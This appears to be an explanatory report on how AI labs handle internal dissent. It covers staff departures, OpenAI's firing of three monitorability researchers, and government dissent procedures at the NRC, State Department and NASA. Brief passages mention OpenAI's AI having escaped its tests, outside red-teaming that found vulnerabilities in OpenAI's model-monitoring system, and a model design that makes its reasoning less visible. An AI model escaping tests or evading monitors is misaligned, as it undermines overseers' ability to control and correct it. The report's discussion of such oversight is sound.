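| Andreas Kirsch, Google DeepMind, 2026 | The Pentagon deal | Public posts | A general defence of the deal | Stayed |
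| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | The race to superintelligence | Public posts on leaving | Amodei mostly agreed but kept building | Left in public |

None of the five people who left is known to have received a full answer and a reasoned refusal first, so their cases can't refute the claim that a fair hearing makes people accept defeat. The cases can't confirm it either, because someone who loses a fair argument and goes back to work has no reason to write an essay about it.

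The cases of Leike, Turner and Coxon suggest a limit to the claim. They objected to what their companies were for, or to something they thought nobody should do. A researcher can lose an argument about a release date and still believe in the company. But it's much harder to keep building a model after concluding that its makers are risking everyone's lives, even if the chief executive replies courteously.

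### Pay, rival offers and exhaustion

Most departures have little to do with losing an argument. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan people were leaving because rivals made generous offers, Google had fallen behind in the AI race, and they wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. Google responded with large retention bonuses for some staff. One engineer, who had long been working 60-hour weeks, said people were burning out. Three of the researchers behind AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic.

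Even a famous researcher's motives for leaving are hard to establish. Jeff Dean had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, stayed when Google made its deal in April, and left in August with several colleagues to start a company. Turner praised him for honouring the pledge but acknowledged that nothing public connects his departure to the deal. Dean said the group wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up, and that Pichai had held several meetings to try to keep them.

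How much people give up is some indication of how strongly they feel. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote his essay. These sacrifices don't show that either of them was right, but they make money an unlikely reason for their leaving. Money is a much more plausible reason to stay, and an engineer who has lost an argument may seem fully committed until their shares vest.

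Retention rates allow a rough comparison between labs. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it had hired at least two years earlier, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Avasare would predict Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. But DeepMind's rate was almost as high without anything like Amodei's notebook, so openness to dissent can't be the main reason people stay.

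The estimates also predate the events of 2026 and include people who left for any reason. Anthropic's value was rising quickly, which would have kept staff there even if they had disliked its leaders. It was also the only large lab that refused the Pentagon's terms, so by the summer of 2026 a Google researcher could move there on principle, for the shares, or for both reasons. A retention rate would count that move as a loss to Google without recording the reason.

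## Where open debate meets confidentiality

Anyone who wants to contradict a leader about an unreleased model needs to know what the model can do and how the company tested it, and so does a colleague who thinks the objection is wrong. But rival companies want the same facts, and each extra person who learns them might pass them on.

### How the risk grows with the audience

Suppose each person who reads a document has one chance in 1,000 of leaking it, and one chance in 50 of knowing something that would correct a mistake in it. If readers act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* readers leaks the document is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and the chance that at least one can correct the mistake is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

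| Readers | Chance that somebody leaks the document | Chance that somebody can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% |
| 2,500 | 92% | Almost 100% |

On these invented figures, a hundred readers would catch most of the mistakes that all 2,500 of Anthropic's employees would, with about a tenth of the risk of a leak. But the result depends heavily on how discreet people are. If each reader had only one chance in 100,000 of leaking, the risk with 2,500 readers would be about 2.5%, and a lab could reasonably show nearly everything to everyone. Real readers also don't act independently, since a post that angers one employee enough to leak it has probably angered others too.

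The calculation covers only the value of finding mistakes. Avasare's case for open challenge also depends on colleagues seeing how a leader answers, and an engineer outside the group of a hundred can't see the exchange. A lab could let everyone follow the argument but limit the technical details to a few people. That would work fairly well for an argument about political donations, but badly for one about whether a model is dangerous, because most employees would have to trust others about the facts in dispute.

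### Amodei's leaked memo

The leak that embarrassed Anthropic in March 2026 exposed opinions rather than technical secrets. In February, Dario Amodei had described himself as "entirely unfiltered" with employees. On 4 March, the news site The Information obtained a memo in which, according to Albergotti, he railed against OpenAI and called President Trump a petty dictator.

Anthropic was then in its dispute with the Pentagon, and the White House had been looking for a way to calm it so that the military could keep using the company's technology. People familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the memo infuriated the administration. They said it encouraged officials to carry out a threat to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could have devastated its finances. Amodei apologised the next day, saying the memo didn't reflect his "careful or considered views".

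The memo may have mattered less than those people thought. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said on a podcast that week that he didn't want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with Anthropic's model because he feared that the policy preferences of the company and its people would affect the results. He could have had that worry without the memo, though the memo wouldn't have eased it.

Albergotti thought that Amodei had gained nothing by writing it, because his public protest had already shown everyone at the company how he felt. He hoped that Amodei would come out of the episode "more mature and calculating", but wondered whether Anthropic could "hold onto its soul". A more calculating chief executive is less likely to provoke the White House, but his posts are less useful to employees who want to know what he really thinks. If Amodei writes every post as though a reporter will see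 it, staff will get the "corpo speak" he says he wants to avoid, and it will contain less for anyone to contradict.

The apology also makes his earlier posts harder to interpret. Employees had understood that Amodei told them what he really thought, and then learned that at least one memo wasn't his considered view. Someone can be sincere when writing in anger and still regret it the next day, but an employee who reads a blunt post about, say, the safety of a new model now has some reason to wonder whether Amodei will stand by it.

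It isn't clear that Amodei became more guarded after the leak. In April, Avasare was still enthusiastically describing the notebooks and the debate in Amodei's channel. But outsiders can't compare what Amodei wrote before and after the leak, and he could change his habits without announcing it, perhaps by saving his frankest remarks for a meeting of ten people. If he did, staff would still be free to challenge his posts but would no longer see the remarks they most wanted to challenge.

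### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Leaders who fear leaks can also dismiss the people they suspect. OpenAI did this to Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on AI safety. Korbak and Balesni studied monitorability, or how well people can check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

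All three had criticised the AI race in public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes a post of 11 September in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but "very happy that Im allowed to say" it. The day before, Balesni had put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. They had also campaigned inside the company. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes them as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

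OpenAI was also looking for a leaker that month. On 1 September The Information had published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improves its performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher.

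The security team found that some of the three had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), which also draws on the Journal. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved service but said using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. The company had other reasons to worry about its secrets, as the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal.

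The Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later the three researchers published a letter to three groups that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI, and the company replied on X the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

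### The allegations and the answers

OpenAI has never publicly described what any of the three did. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. Outsiders know of more specific allegations only because the researchers repeated them or the Journal reported them.

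Korbak says that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. The head of safety said the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. He responded that "talking to METR was my job". In their letter, Korbak and colleagues add that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time.

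This defence is reasonable but incomplete. A company can appoint someone to talk to an auditor without allowing them to share everything, and someone can make every effort to follow a policy and still break it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which messages it objected to, what information they contained, or which rule they broke. It also calls its policies "clear", while the letter describes them as unfinished, a disagreement that a dated copy of the rules would settle.

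Balesni has said that OpenAI dismissed him for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations", though it isn't clear whether those were the company's words or his own. He had been trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which required talking to outsiders. According to the letter, he discussed the work with board members and top executives, understood that senior people supported it, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

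Nobody has disclosed what was in those documents or whether any executive approved them. Removing the sensitive details suggests that Balesni was careful, but also that he decided for himself what counted as sensitive. OpenAI might object to that even if every decision was sensible. But executives who supported an agreement between rival companies must have expected him to tell those companies something.

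Wang says that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they hadn't. The executive's messages appeared among her own in her inbox. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

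Her account is the easiest of the three to check, because her requests to IT and the record of which messages she opened should still exist. If it is accurate and complete, dismissing her looks very harsh. But OpenAI alleges several violations and may have others in mind. It hasn't named the executive, described the email or said whether she opened any other emails. The letter also mentions a rumour that one or more of the researchers had shared a memo meant for the board. The three say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they have had no chance to answer it.

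They also deny being the source for The Information's article and say they don't know who was. They point out that the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits to models that people can't monitor. That is plausible, although another researcher with the same aims might have thought publicity would help.

The letter does not mention Signal or Greenblatt. The three make a general denial of breaking any rules, but they don't answer the most damaging suspicion in detail. Disappearing messages look bad and make it harder for senders to prove that they shared nothing confidential. But people also use them for innocent reasons, such as limiting the damage if someone steals a phone. Sutskever also used a disappearing email to send his memo to OpenAI's directors.

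### Whether the rules were a pretext

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the three firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the company fired the three researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

Some evidence supports OpenAI's denial. Hundreds of its employees had signed the pacing petition, and one of its vice presidents had publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast. If the company wanted to punish public criticism, it had plenty of other people to choose from, many of whom had no unusual access to secrets. Although a company can frighten its critics by dismissing only a few of them, it would be strange to start with three people whose dismissal was bound to look like an attack on safety research.

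The denial does not address contact with outside safety groups, the reason Korbak and Balesni give for their dismissal. OpenAI's position on this is unclear. The Straits Times reported on 2 October that the alleged violations included work involving an external organisation that evaluates AI models. About a week later, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation when it explained them to Forlini. Korbak could therefore be right about why he was dismissed even if, as OpenAI says, his posts on X had nothing to do with it.

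An employee can also break a real rule but be fired for being a nuisance. Wang wrote that the three were "not the first" whom OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. In April 2024 it fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. By his account, the company told him that he was being fired rather than just warned because he had written a memo about its security. If so, OpenAI punished him more severely for the leak because of his dissent.

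Determining whether this happened in 2026 would require knowing how OpenAI treats employees who break the same rules but don't criticise it. Plenty of its staff probably use Signal. If the company only warned a salesperson for discussing an unreleased product there, dismissing Balesni for something similar would look like retaliation. If it had dismissed salespeople too, Balesni's explanation would be much weaker. OpenAI has this information, but the three researchers probably don't.

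### Whose trust the dismissals damaged

In its reply, quoted by ABC News, OpenAI wrote that its work was impossible without "a high degree of trust", meaning its own trust in its staff. There is a good argument that open dissent depends on this trust, and that enforcing confidentiality therefore protects dissent. A lab can let researchers read about unreleased models and argue over them only if it expects nearly all of them to keep quiet outside the lab. If it ignores serious breaches, its leaders will eventually tell fewer people what is going on, and those who kept the rules will lose as much as the person who broke them.

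The researchers worry about employees' trust in the company. They wrote that if behaviour that was normal last month is now a reason for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". People who don't know where the line is will avoid anything that might cross it, so a researcher who isn't sure whether OpenAI allows a call to METR may not make the call, even if the company would have welcomed it.

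Both claims could be true. OpenAI may have had good reasons to stop trusting all three, and the dismissals may still have frightened several hundred other people. Or the rules may have been clear to most employees, who would then have learned little from the dismissals. No one can fully judge either claim while the conduct remains secret, but staff have to take more on faith to accept OpenAI's version, because the company hasn't publicly described the alleged breach of trust.

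OpenAI has some good reasons for saying little. Describing leaked information can amount to leaking it again, and publishing an employee's offences can be unfair to the employee and invite a lawsuit. Even so, OpenAI could have given Korbak its reason in writing without telling anyone else, and could have asked the three about the board memo before the rumour spread. It could also publish its rules on talking to outside evaluators without naming anyone. People care most about fair procedures when the outcome is bad, and these steps would have disclosed very little confidential information.

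Secrecy can also make a company less safe. For three weeks in July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own models, and METR reported vulnerabilities. OpenAI replied that it had patched those affecting the systems it was using, but METR said it hadn't checked this. Outsiders can do this sort of work only if employees feel free to answer their questions. If an employee gives a cautious half-answer because of what happened to Korbak, the testers may miss something without anyone knowing.

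### What would show a chilling effect

OpenAI staff have complained of this before. In Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. Yet two years later, OpenAI researchers were saying publicly that the company's technology might kill everyone. Either the chilling effect had faded or it had applied only to formal research.

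The letter is weak evidence of a new one. Its writers no longer worked at OpenAI, had strong reasons to think badly of the dismissals, and published it about a week after them. They may well have heard from frightened friends, but frightened people are more likely to get in touch than colleagues who thought the company was right.

Better evidence would come from employees not involved in the case. OpenAI could count how many employees raised a safety concern under their own name in the months before and after the dismissals, and how many contacted outside evaluators through approved channels. September would be a poor starting point because Jacob Coxon's resignation had prompted unusual frankness that was likely to fade anyway. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic over the same months would help. If the number of employees raising concerns under their own name fell by half at OpenAI and by a tenth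 at Anthropic, the dismissals would be a likely cause.

The count would also have to separate objections from leaks. OpenAI presumably wanted fewer people to discuss model designs with outsiders, so a drop in those conversations might only mean that staff were following the rules. But a drop in complaints on internal channels would be a bad sign, because those complaints reveal no secrets that colleagues don't already know. A confidential survey could ask people whether they have withheld a concern since October, and why.

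Their reasons matter because employees also stay silent when they expect nothing to change. Months before OpenAI's AI escaped its tests, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't doing enough about security, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report in The Straits Times. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible to keep the models' release on schedule. If those two have said nothing since October, fear may have little to do with it. The dismissals can't have caused a problem that existed months earlier, though they may have made it worse by making it risky to speak up when doing so already seemed pointless.

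### After the company's reply

The three had asked OpenAI to keep a promise Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They feared the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. They also asked it to stop making its models harder to monitor, to reaffirm publicly that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to explain how employees may work with outside safety groups.

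OpenAI still planned to work with outsiders. By 23 October it said that it was finalising contracts with third-party safety assessors and would give details in the coming weeks. On 2 November it announced that researchers from an organisation called Cathedral Systems would work with its teams and models in a security project, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). So the worst of the researchers' fears looks exaggerated. But contracting outsiders to examine particular systems is different from letting a researcher ring an expert about something odd they noticed, and OpenAI did not say in either announcement whether a researcher could safely make such a call.

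Much less is public about what their colleagues did. Wang had urged them to "take a stand now", warning that they could be next. In November more than two dozen people spoke anonymously to Axios about the rift at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters cited five people familiar with OpenAI on concerns that employees had raised before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. These reports suggest that the dismissals didn't stop people from talking to the press, although some of the sources may have left long ago, and people talked to reporters anonymously before October too. If employees have become more careful in OpenAI's own channels but still talk to reporters, the company has discouraged internal dissent, which it can answer, without stopping the disclosures to the press that it was trying to prevent.

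## Procedures for recording dissent without blocking a decision

Supporters of open dissent want leaders to hear objections and answer them, while critics mostly want to avoid reopening decisions. A company could try to satisfy both with written rules on who may object, who must answer, who decides and when the argument ends. Under these rules, objectors would get a reasoned reply but could not veto the decision.

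The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, State Department and NASA have had rules for recording dissent for decades, so there is some evidence about how such rules work. Technology companies more often rely on "disagree and commit", which requires much less paperwork.

### Disagree and commit

Most accounts trace the rule "disagree and commit" to the chipmaker Intel. In *High Output Management* (1983), Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, asked people to support a decision even if they had argued against it. He also wanted managers to settle beforehand who would decide, by when, whom they would consult and who could veto the result, though people who quote the rule usually leave this out.

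In the shareholder letter *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, recommended the phrase "disagree and commit" as a way to save time when people can't agree and nobody can know the answer. His example was a show that the Amazon Studios team wanted to make. Bezos told them that it might not be interesting enough, that it would be complicated to produce, that the business terms weren't very good and that Amazon had plenty of other opportunities. The team still wanted to go ahead, so he wrote back at once that he disagreed but would commit, and that he hoped the show would become the most watched thing Amazon had ever made.

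Bezos was the boss in this story and chose to give way when he could have stopped the show, whereas an engineer who loses an argument with Dario Amodei has to commit or leave. The stakes for Amazon were also low, since the worst likely outcome was an expensive flop.

Bezos limited the idea in ways that would exclude some of the hardest decisions at an AI lab. He recommended quick, light procedures for decisions that a company can reverse, and thought most decisions need only about 70% of the information one would like, provided the company is good at correcting its mistakes. If a lab's model helps someone make a bioweapon, the lab can't undo the harm the way Amazon can cancel a bad show.

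He also distinguished ordinary disagreements from disputes between teams with different aims. No number of meetings will settle those disputes, he wrote, so teams should take them to senior leaders quickly. Otherwise whoever has more stamina wins. Amazon had such a dispute when it let outside sellers compete with it on its own product pages. Many employees disagreed with the plan, and it led to hundreds of smaller decisions, many of which had to go to the senior team.

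The disagreement over whether to keep training frontier models looks like a dispute of this second kind. But at a lab, the senior leader who would settle it is usually part of it. Bezos also asked for commitment with the question "will you gamble with me on it?" A researcher who thinks a training run could kill millions of people can't reasonably accept that gamble, because most of the people who could die haven't agreed to it. A lab could let such a researcher move to other work without penalty, which would respect their objection and leave the decision in place.

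### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects US nuclear plants, created its differing professional opinion programme in 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. Staff and contractors use it to challenge positions the agency has already taken. Since 2006, employees have also been able to formally refuse to concur with a draft document.

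The NRC (2023) set out these steps for challenging an established position:

1. The employee discusses the disagreement with a supervisor, unless there is a good reason not to.
2. If that fails, they file a form describing the agency's position, their own view, what could happen if the agency rejects it, and some alternatives. They can do this in working hours and suggest people for the review panel.
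3. A programme manager screens the form and may try to broker a quick settlement. The manager can reject an issue that the same person has raised before, unless there is significant new information.
4. A panel, normally of three experts, agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates and writes a report. One member comes from the employee's list if they supplied one, and the chair can't be their boss or their boss's boss.
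5. A senior manager, usually the head of the office that produced the disputed document, decides and explains the decision in writing. The panel's advice isn't binding.
6. An employee who still disagrees has 15 business days to appeal, generally to the agency's top career official, whose decision is final. Contractors can't appeal.

The employee must then carry out any assigned work that follows from the decision, even if they still think it is wrong. This is a form of "disagree and commit", but the employee first gets an independent review and written reasons.

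The NRC also handles confidential material sensibly. While a case is open, colleagues can learn what it is about, but only people who need the documents may see them. Staff can find closed cases on an internal website. An employee who wants to stay anonymous can ask a manager to file on their behalf.

NRC rules forbid managers to punish people for using the programme, including in appraisals, and anyone who retaliates may be disciplined. These protections don't seem to have reassured users. According to *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, every user who answered a 2016 survey reported some negative consequence, such as different duties or exclusion from meetings. In 2013, 75% of respondents who had refused to concur with a draft said they got a worse performance rating as a result.

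Few people can have answered either survey, because the NRC received only a little over three differing professional opinions and almost 15 non-concurrences a year between 2010 and 2018. Respondents also reported what they believed had happened to them, and someone can miss a meeting for reasons other than retaliation. But fear of retaliation wasn't limited to people who had used these procedures. In a 2015 survey of the whole agency, 20% of respondents didn't think they could raise concerns without that fear.

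The programme has changed some decisions. In 2019 an employee objected to the agency's handling of a reactor fuel issue, lost, and appealed. The top career official then thanked the employee and said several important changes had followed or would follow. The Project On Government Oversight found that such changes and clarifications were not uncommon.

The people Harrison interviewed for *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (2018) widely agreed that the NRC should keep the programme even if it never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal hearing and a reply. This reasoning is close to the relational explanation of procedural justice. Harrison also warned against judging the programme by the number of cases, which can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

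Critics of open dissent will focus more on the delays. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120. By 2023 the target was 135 business days, or about six months. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, complained that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant".

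In March 2026, under pressure from Congress and the White House to license reactors faster, the NRC cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days. The new target for drafts, which had been taking 59 business days, is 11 to 15. Staff now rank each case by its importance to safety and check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue. Reviewers work on nothing else until they finish a case.

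Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days, but both concerned drafts, and the speed of a review doesn't show how good it was. Most of the dissenters the NRC surveyed in 2018 cared more about whether the process worked than how long it took.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In April 1970 about 250 State Department employees sent the Secretary of State a statement opposing the US bombing of Cambodia. According to the American Foreign Service Association, President Nixon wanted to fire them, but the department resisted and they kept their jobs. The following year the department created the Dissent Channel, partly because its leaders weren't hearing about disagreements and partly because officials were leaking them.

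An employee using the State Department's Dissent Channel writes a message to the policy planning staff in the Secretary's office, who usually reply within 60 days. Nobody has to investigate or decide who is right. Employees can use the channel only to object to substantive foreign policy, not to how the department manages them.

Colleagues don't normally see messages sent through the State Department's Dissent Channel, so this isn't open dissent. Under the 1998 edition of the department's *Foreign Affairs Manual*, the department can discipline anyone who retaliates against a user of the channel or reveals who wrote a message to someone with no right to know.

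State Department staff have seldom used the Dissent Channel. The department received more than 200 messages between 1971 and 1995, about eight a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*. One former officer called the channel a "nuclear option". Some staff assume that a colleague who uses it has failed to persuade anyone in the normal way or wants recognition.

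There is less evidence of influence here than at the NRC. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes criticised the confusing division of responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan, and his message reached the Secretary and prompted a reassessment. Joseph Cassidy's experience was more typical. He challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion. He couldn't recall a formal reply, and learned long afterwards that the planning staff had seen merit in his argument but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

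The Project On Government Oversight also describes two cases in which the department confirmed retaliation. In 1978 an employment board found that an ambassador had punished Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, for using the channel and pushed him into retirement. The ambassador stayed in office three more years. In the 1990s the ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, retaliated against two subordinates who had opposed giving a visa to the president of Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party. She received a formal reprimand but kept her job. A ban on retaliation is unlikely to reassure anyone who knows these cases.

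In early 2017, more than 1,000 State Department employees signed a message against President Trump's travel ban. It leaked, and the White House press secretary said that dissenters "should either get with the program or they can go". The message's main author, Bethany Milton, never felt any retaliation but believed that someone else had. In December 2023, employees and union officials praised the Biden administration for engaging with dissent, according to Government Executive's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent* (2023). The channel was largely the same in both years, so its value seems to depend heavily on who is in charge.

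### NASA after Columbia

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its seven astronauts, investigators recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority with its own funding and no responsibility for a programme's cost or schedule. NASA now has separate "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and health, whose funding does not depend on the project manager.

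These procedures also help people to dissent. NASA's rules (2023) let a team member agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent, an option that "disagree and commit" leaves out.

At NASA, a formal dissent starts when someone asks for one. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, and each adds its own position, reasons and recommendations. They present this jointly to the next level of management. If the dissenter still objects, they can appeal level by level, up to the head of NASA. A manager who rejects a dissent while the dissenter is still appealing must explain why to the dissenter and to the manager's own superiors. In the early version of the process, the decision also became part of the project's record, according to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*.

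The joint statement is probably the most useful idea here for an AI lab. To write one, two researchers who disagree about a release would have to work out whether they disagree about a test result, what it means, or how much risk is acceptable. These are easy to mix up in a long Slack thread.

NASA usually puts a disputed decision on hold while the dissent is being resolved, but managers can go ahead if they accept responsibility for the risk. This gives a dissenter some power to delay but no veto, and leaves a record of who chose to proceed.

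Some NASA engineers think formal dissent can save time. In *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) warned against "churn", in which a disagreement keeps distracting people because nobody has forced a resolution. Most often, people keep objecting after a programme has accepted a technical risk, but never file a formal dissent. They also used the term for threatening a formal dissent to delay a decision, and for continuing to object after the formal dissent process has ended.

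NASA keeps no central record of dissents, so it is hard to tell how well the system works. At least two dissents had reached the head of the agency by 2020. One NASA safety manager helped with two cases, which took between four and seven months. NASA forbids retaliation, but its dissent policy names no specific penalty for it, and there are no figures on how many dissenters have faced it. One of NASA's engineering directorates gives its highest award, which includes cash, to people who dissent to protect engineering quality.

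### What frontier developers have now

AI labs' written procedures are mostly for reporting rule violations. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to let staff anonymously report possible breaches to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. It also promised to protect them from retaliation and to send reports about the officer to the board.

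This was useful for anyone who thought Anthropic had skipped a required test. It would not have helped employees who opposed the company's decision in early 2026 to drop its pledge on training, because changing a policy doesn't violate it. They would have had to rely on informal argument, such as a post in Amodei's channel, which nobody has to answer.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, forbids retaliation, lets staff take concerns to several people or an anonymous hotline, and confirms that they may go to government agencies. But it mainly covers suspected breaches of the law or company rules. A researcher who thinks a lawful release is reckless can call the hotline, but has no right to a panel, a reasoned decision or an appeal.

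California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further. It protects employees who report concerns if they reasonably believe that a frontier developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee may therefore report such a danger even if the company has broken no law.

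Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and report to officers and directors at least every quarter. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This burden of proof matters when an employee may have broken a rule but also annoyed executives.

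SB 53's main weakness is that its special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon might not qualify, and a recruiter almost certainly wouldn't. California's general whistleblower law covers other staff, but mainly when they report breaches of the law. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act. It doesn't mention journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his contact with METR.

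| Procedure | What people can raise | What they get back | Does it cover a lawful decision they think unwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC differing professional opinion | A technical, legal or policy position | A panel review, written reasons and, for employees, an appeal | Yes |
| State Department Dissent Channel | Foreign policy | A reply, usually within 60 days | Yes |
| NASA formal dissent | Any decision they think is against NASA's interests | A decision from higher managers, with appeals to the top | Yes |
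| Anthropic's 2024 reporting route | Breaches of its scaling policy | An investigation | No |
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Mainly breaches of law or company rules | A review by the company | Mostly no |
| SB 53's internal channel | Breaches of the act, or a catastrophic danger | Monthly updates | Only if the danger is specific and severe enough |

SB 53 would probably not cover a general belief that the industry is moving too fast, or Alex Turner's objection to Google's Pentagon contract, which was about what the company ought to do. Yet disputes like these have divided the labs more than allegations of lawbreaking have.

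### The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because those protections cover mainly illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments.

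One of the letter's requests was that companies stop using contracts to prevent people from criticising them over risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely met this request. OpenAI had withdrawn such terms shortly before the letter, and Anthropic promised in its October 2024 policy not to use such agreements in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

The signers also wanted an anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. SB 53 provides part of this, since reports through the internal channel must reach directors and covered employees can go to the attorney general. But it doesn't give former staff the right to use the internal channel or require companies to involve an independent organisation.

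The third request was for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Hundreds of employees now do so, but mostly because their employers tolerate it, and the October dismissals left some unsure what OpenAI allows.

Companies have not met the signers' last request, which was not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after every other route has failed. Companies can object that employees would decide for themselves when the other routes had failed. An appeal to an outside body could answer much of that objection, because employees would have somewhere to go before the press.

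### Whether both sides could accept a formal procedure

A lab could combine the NRC's panel and written reasons with NASA's joint statement of facts. Critics of open dissent would get a clear end to each argument, since nobody could reopen an issue without significant new information, and supporters would get a right to an answer. Turner spent weeks asking Google's policy staff for a yes or no. Under rules like the NRC's, a named manager would have had to reply with reasons.

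Reviewing formal objections seems to take little staff time. The NRC, whose staff is not much larger than Anthropic's, receives at most about ten a year. If three people worked full time for 21 business days on each, they would spend 630 working days a year, slightly less than three full-time jobs. A lab where anyone may contradict the chief executive might get many more cases, but it could screen them by importance, as the NRC now does.

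Timing is a bigger problem. Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei about Claude 3.7 Sonnet only days before its planned release, so even a three-week review would have finished too late unless the company delayed the release. A lab would need something like the NRC's process for drafts, which lets people object before leaders have committed to a decision. It would also have to tell staff about important decisions early enough for them to use that process.

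A formal procedure could also hide disagreements that colleagues would learn from if they were argued in the open. The lab could reduce this problem by showing staff the closed cases, with the secrets removed. Harrison noted that the US Food and Drug Administration got better results in its staff surveys after making differing opinions much more visible.

The surveys at the NRC show that good rules alone don't make people feel safe. A lab would have to check objectors' appraisals and assignments for a year or two after they object, preferably through someone outside their chain of command. SB 53 may soon provide a little evidence about the labs themselves, because from 2027 California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year.

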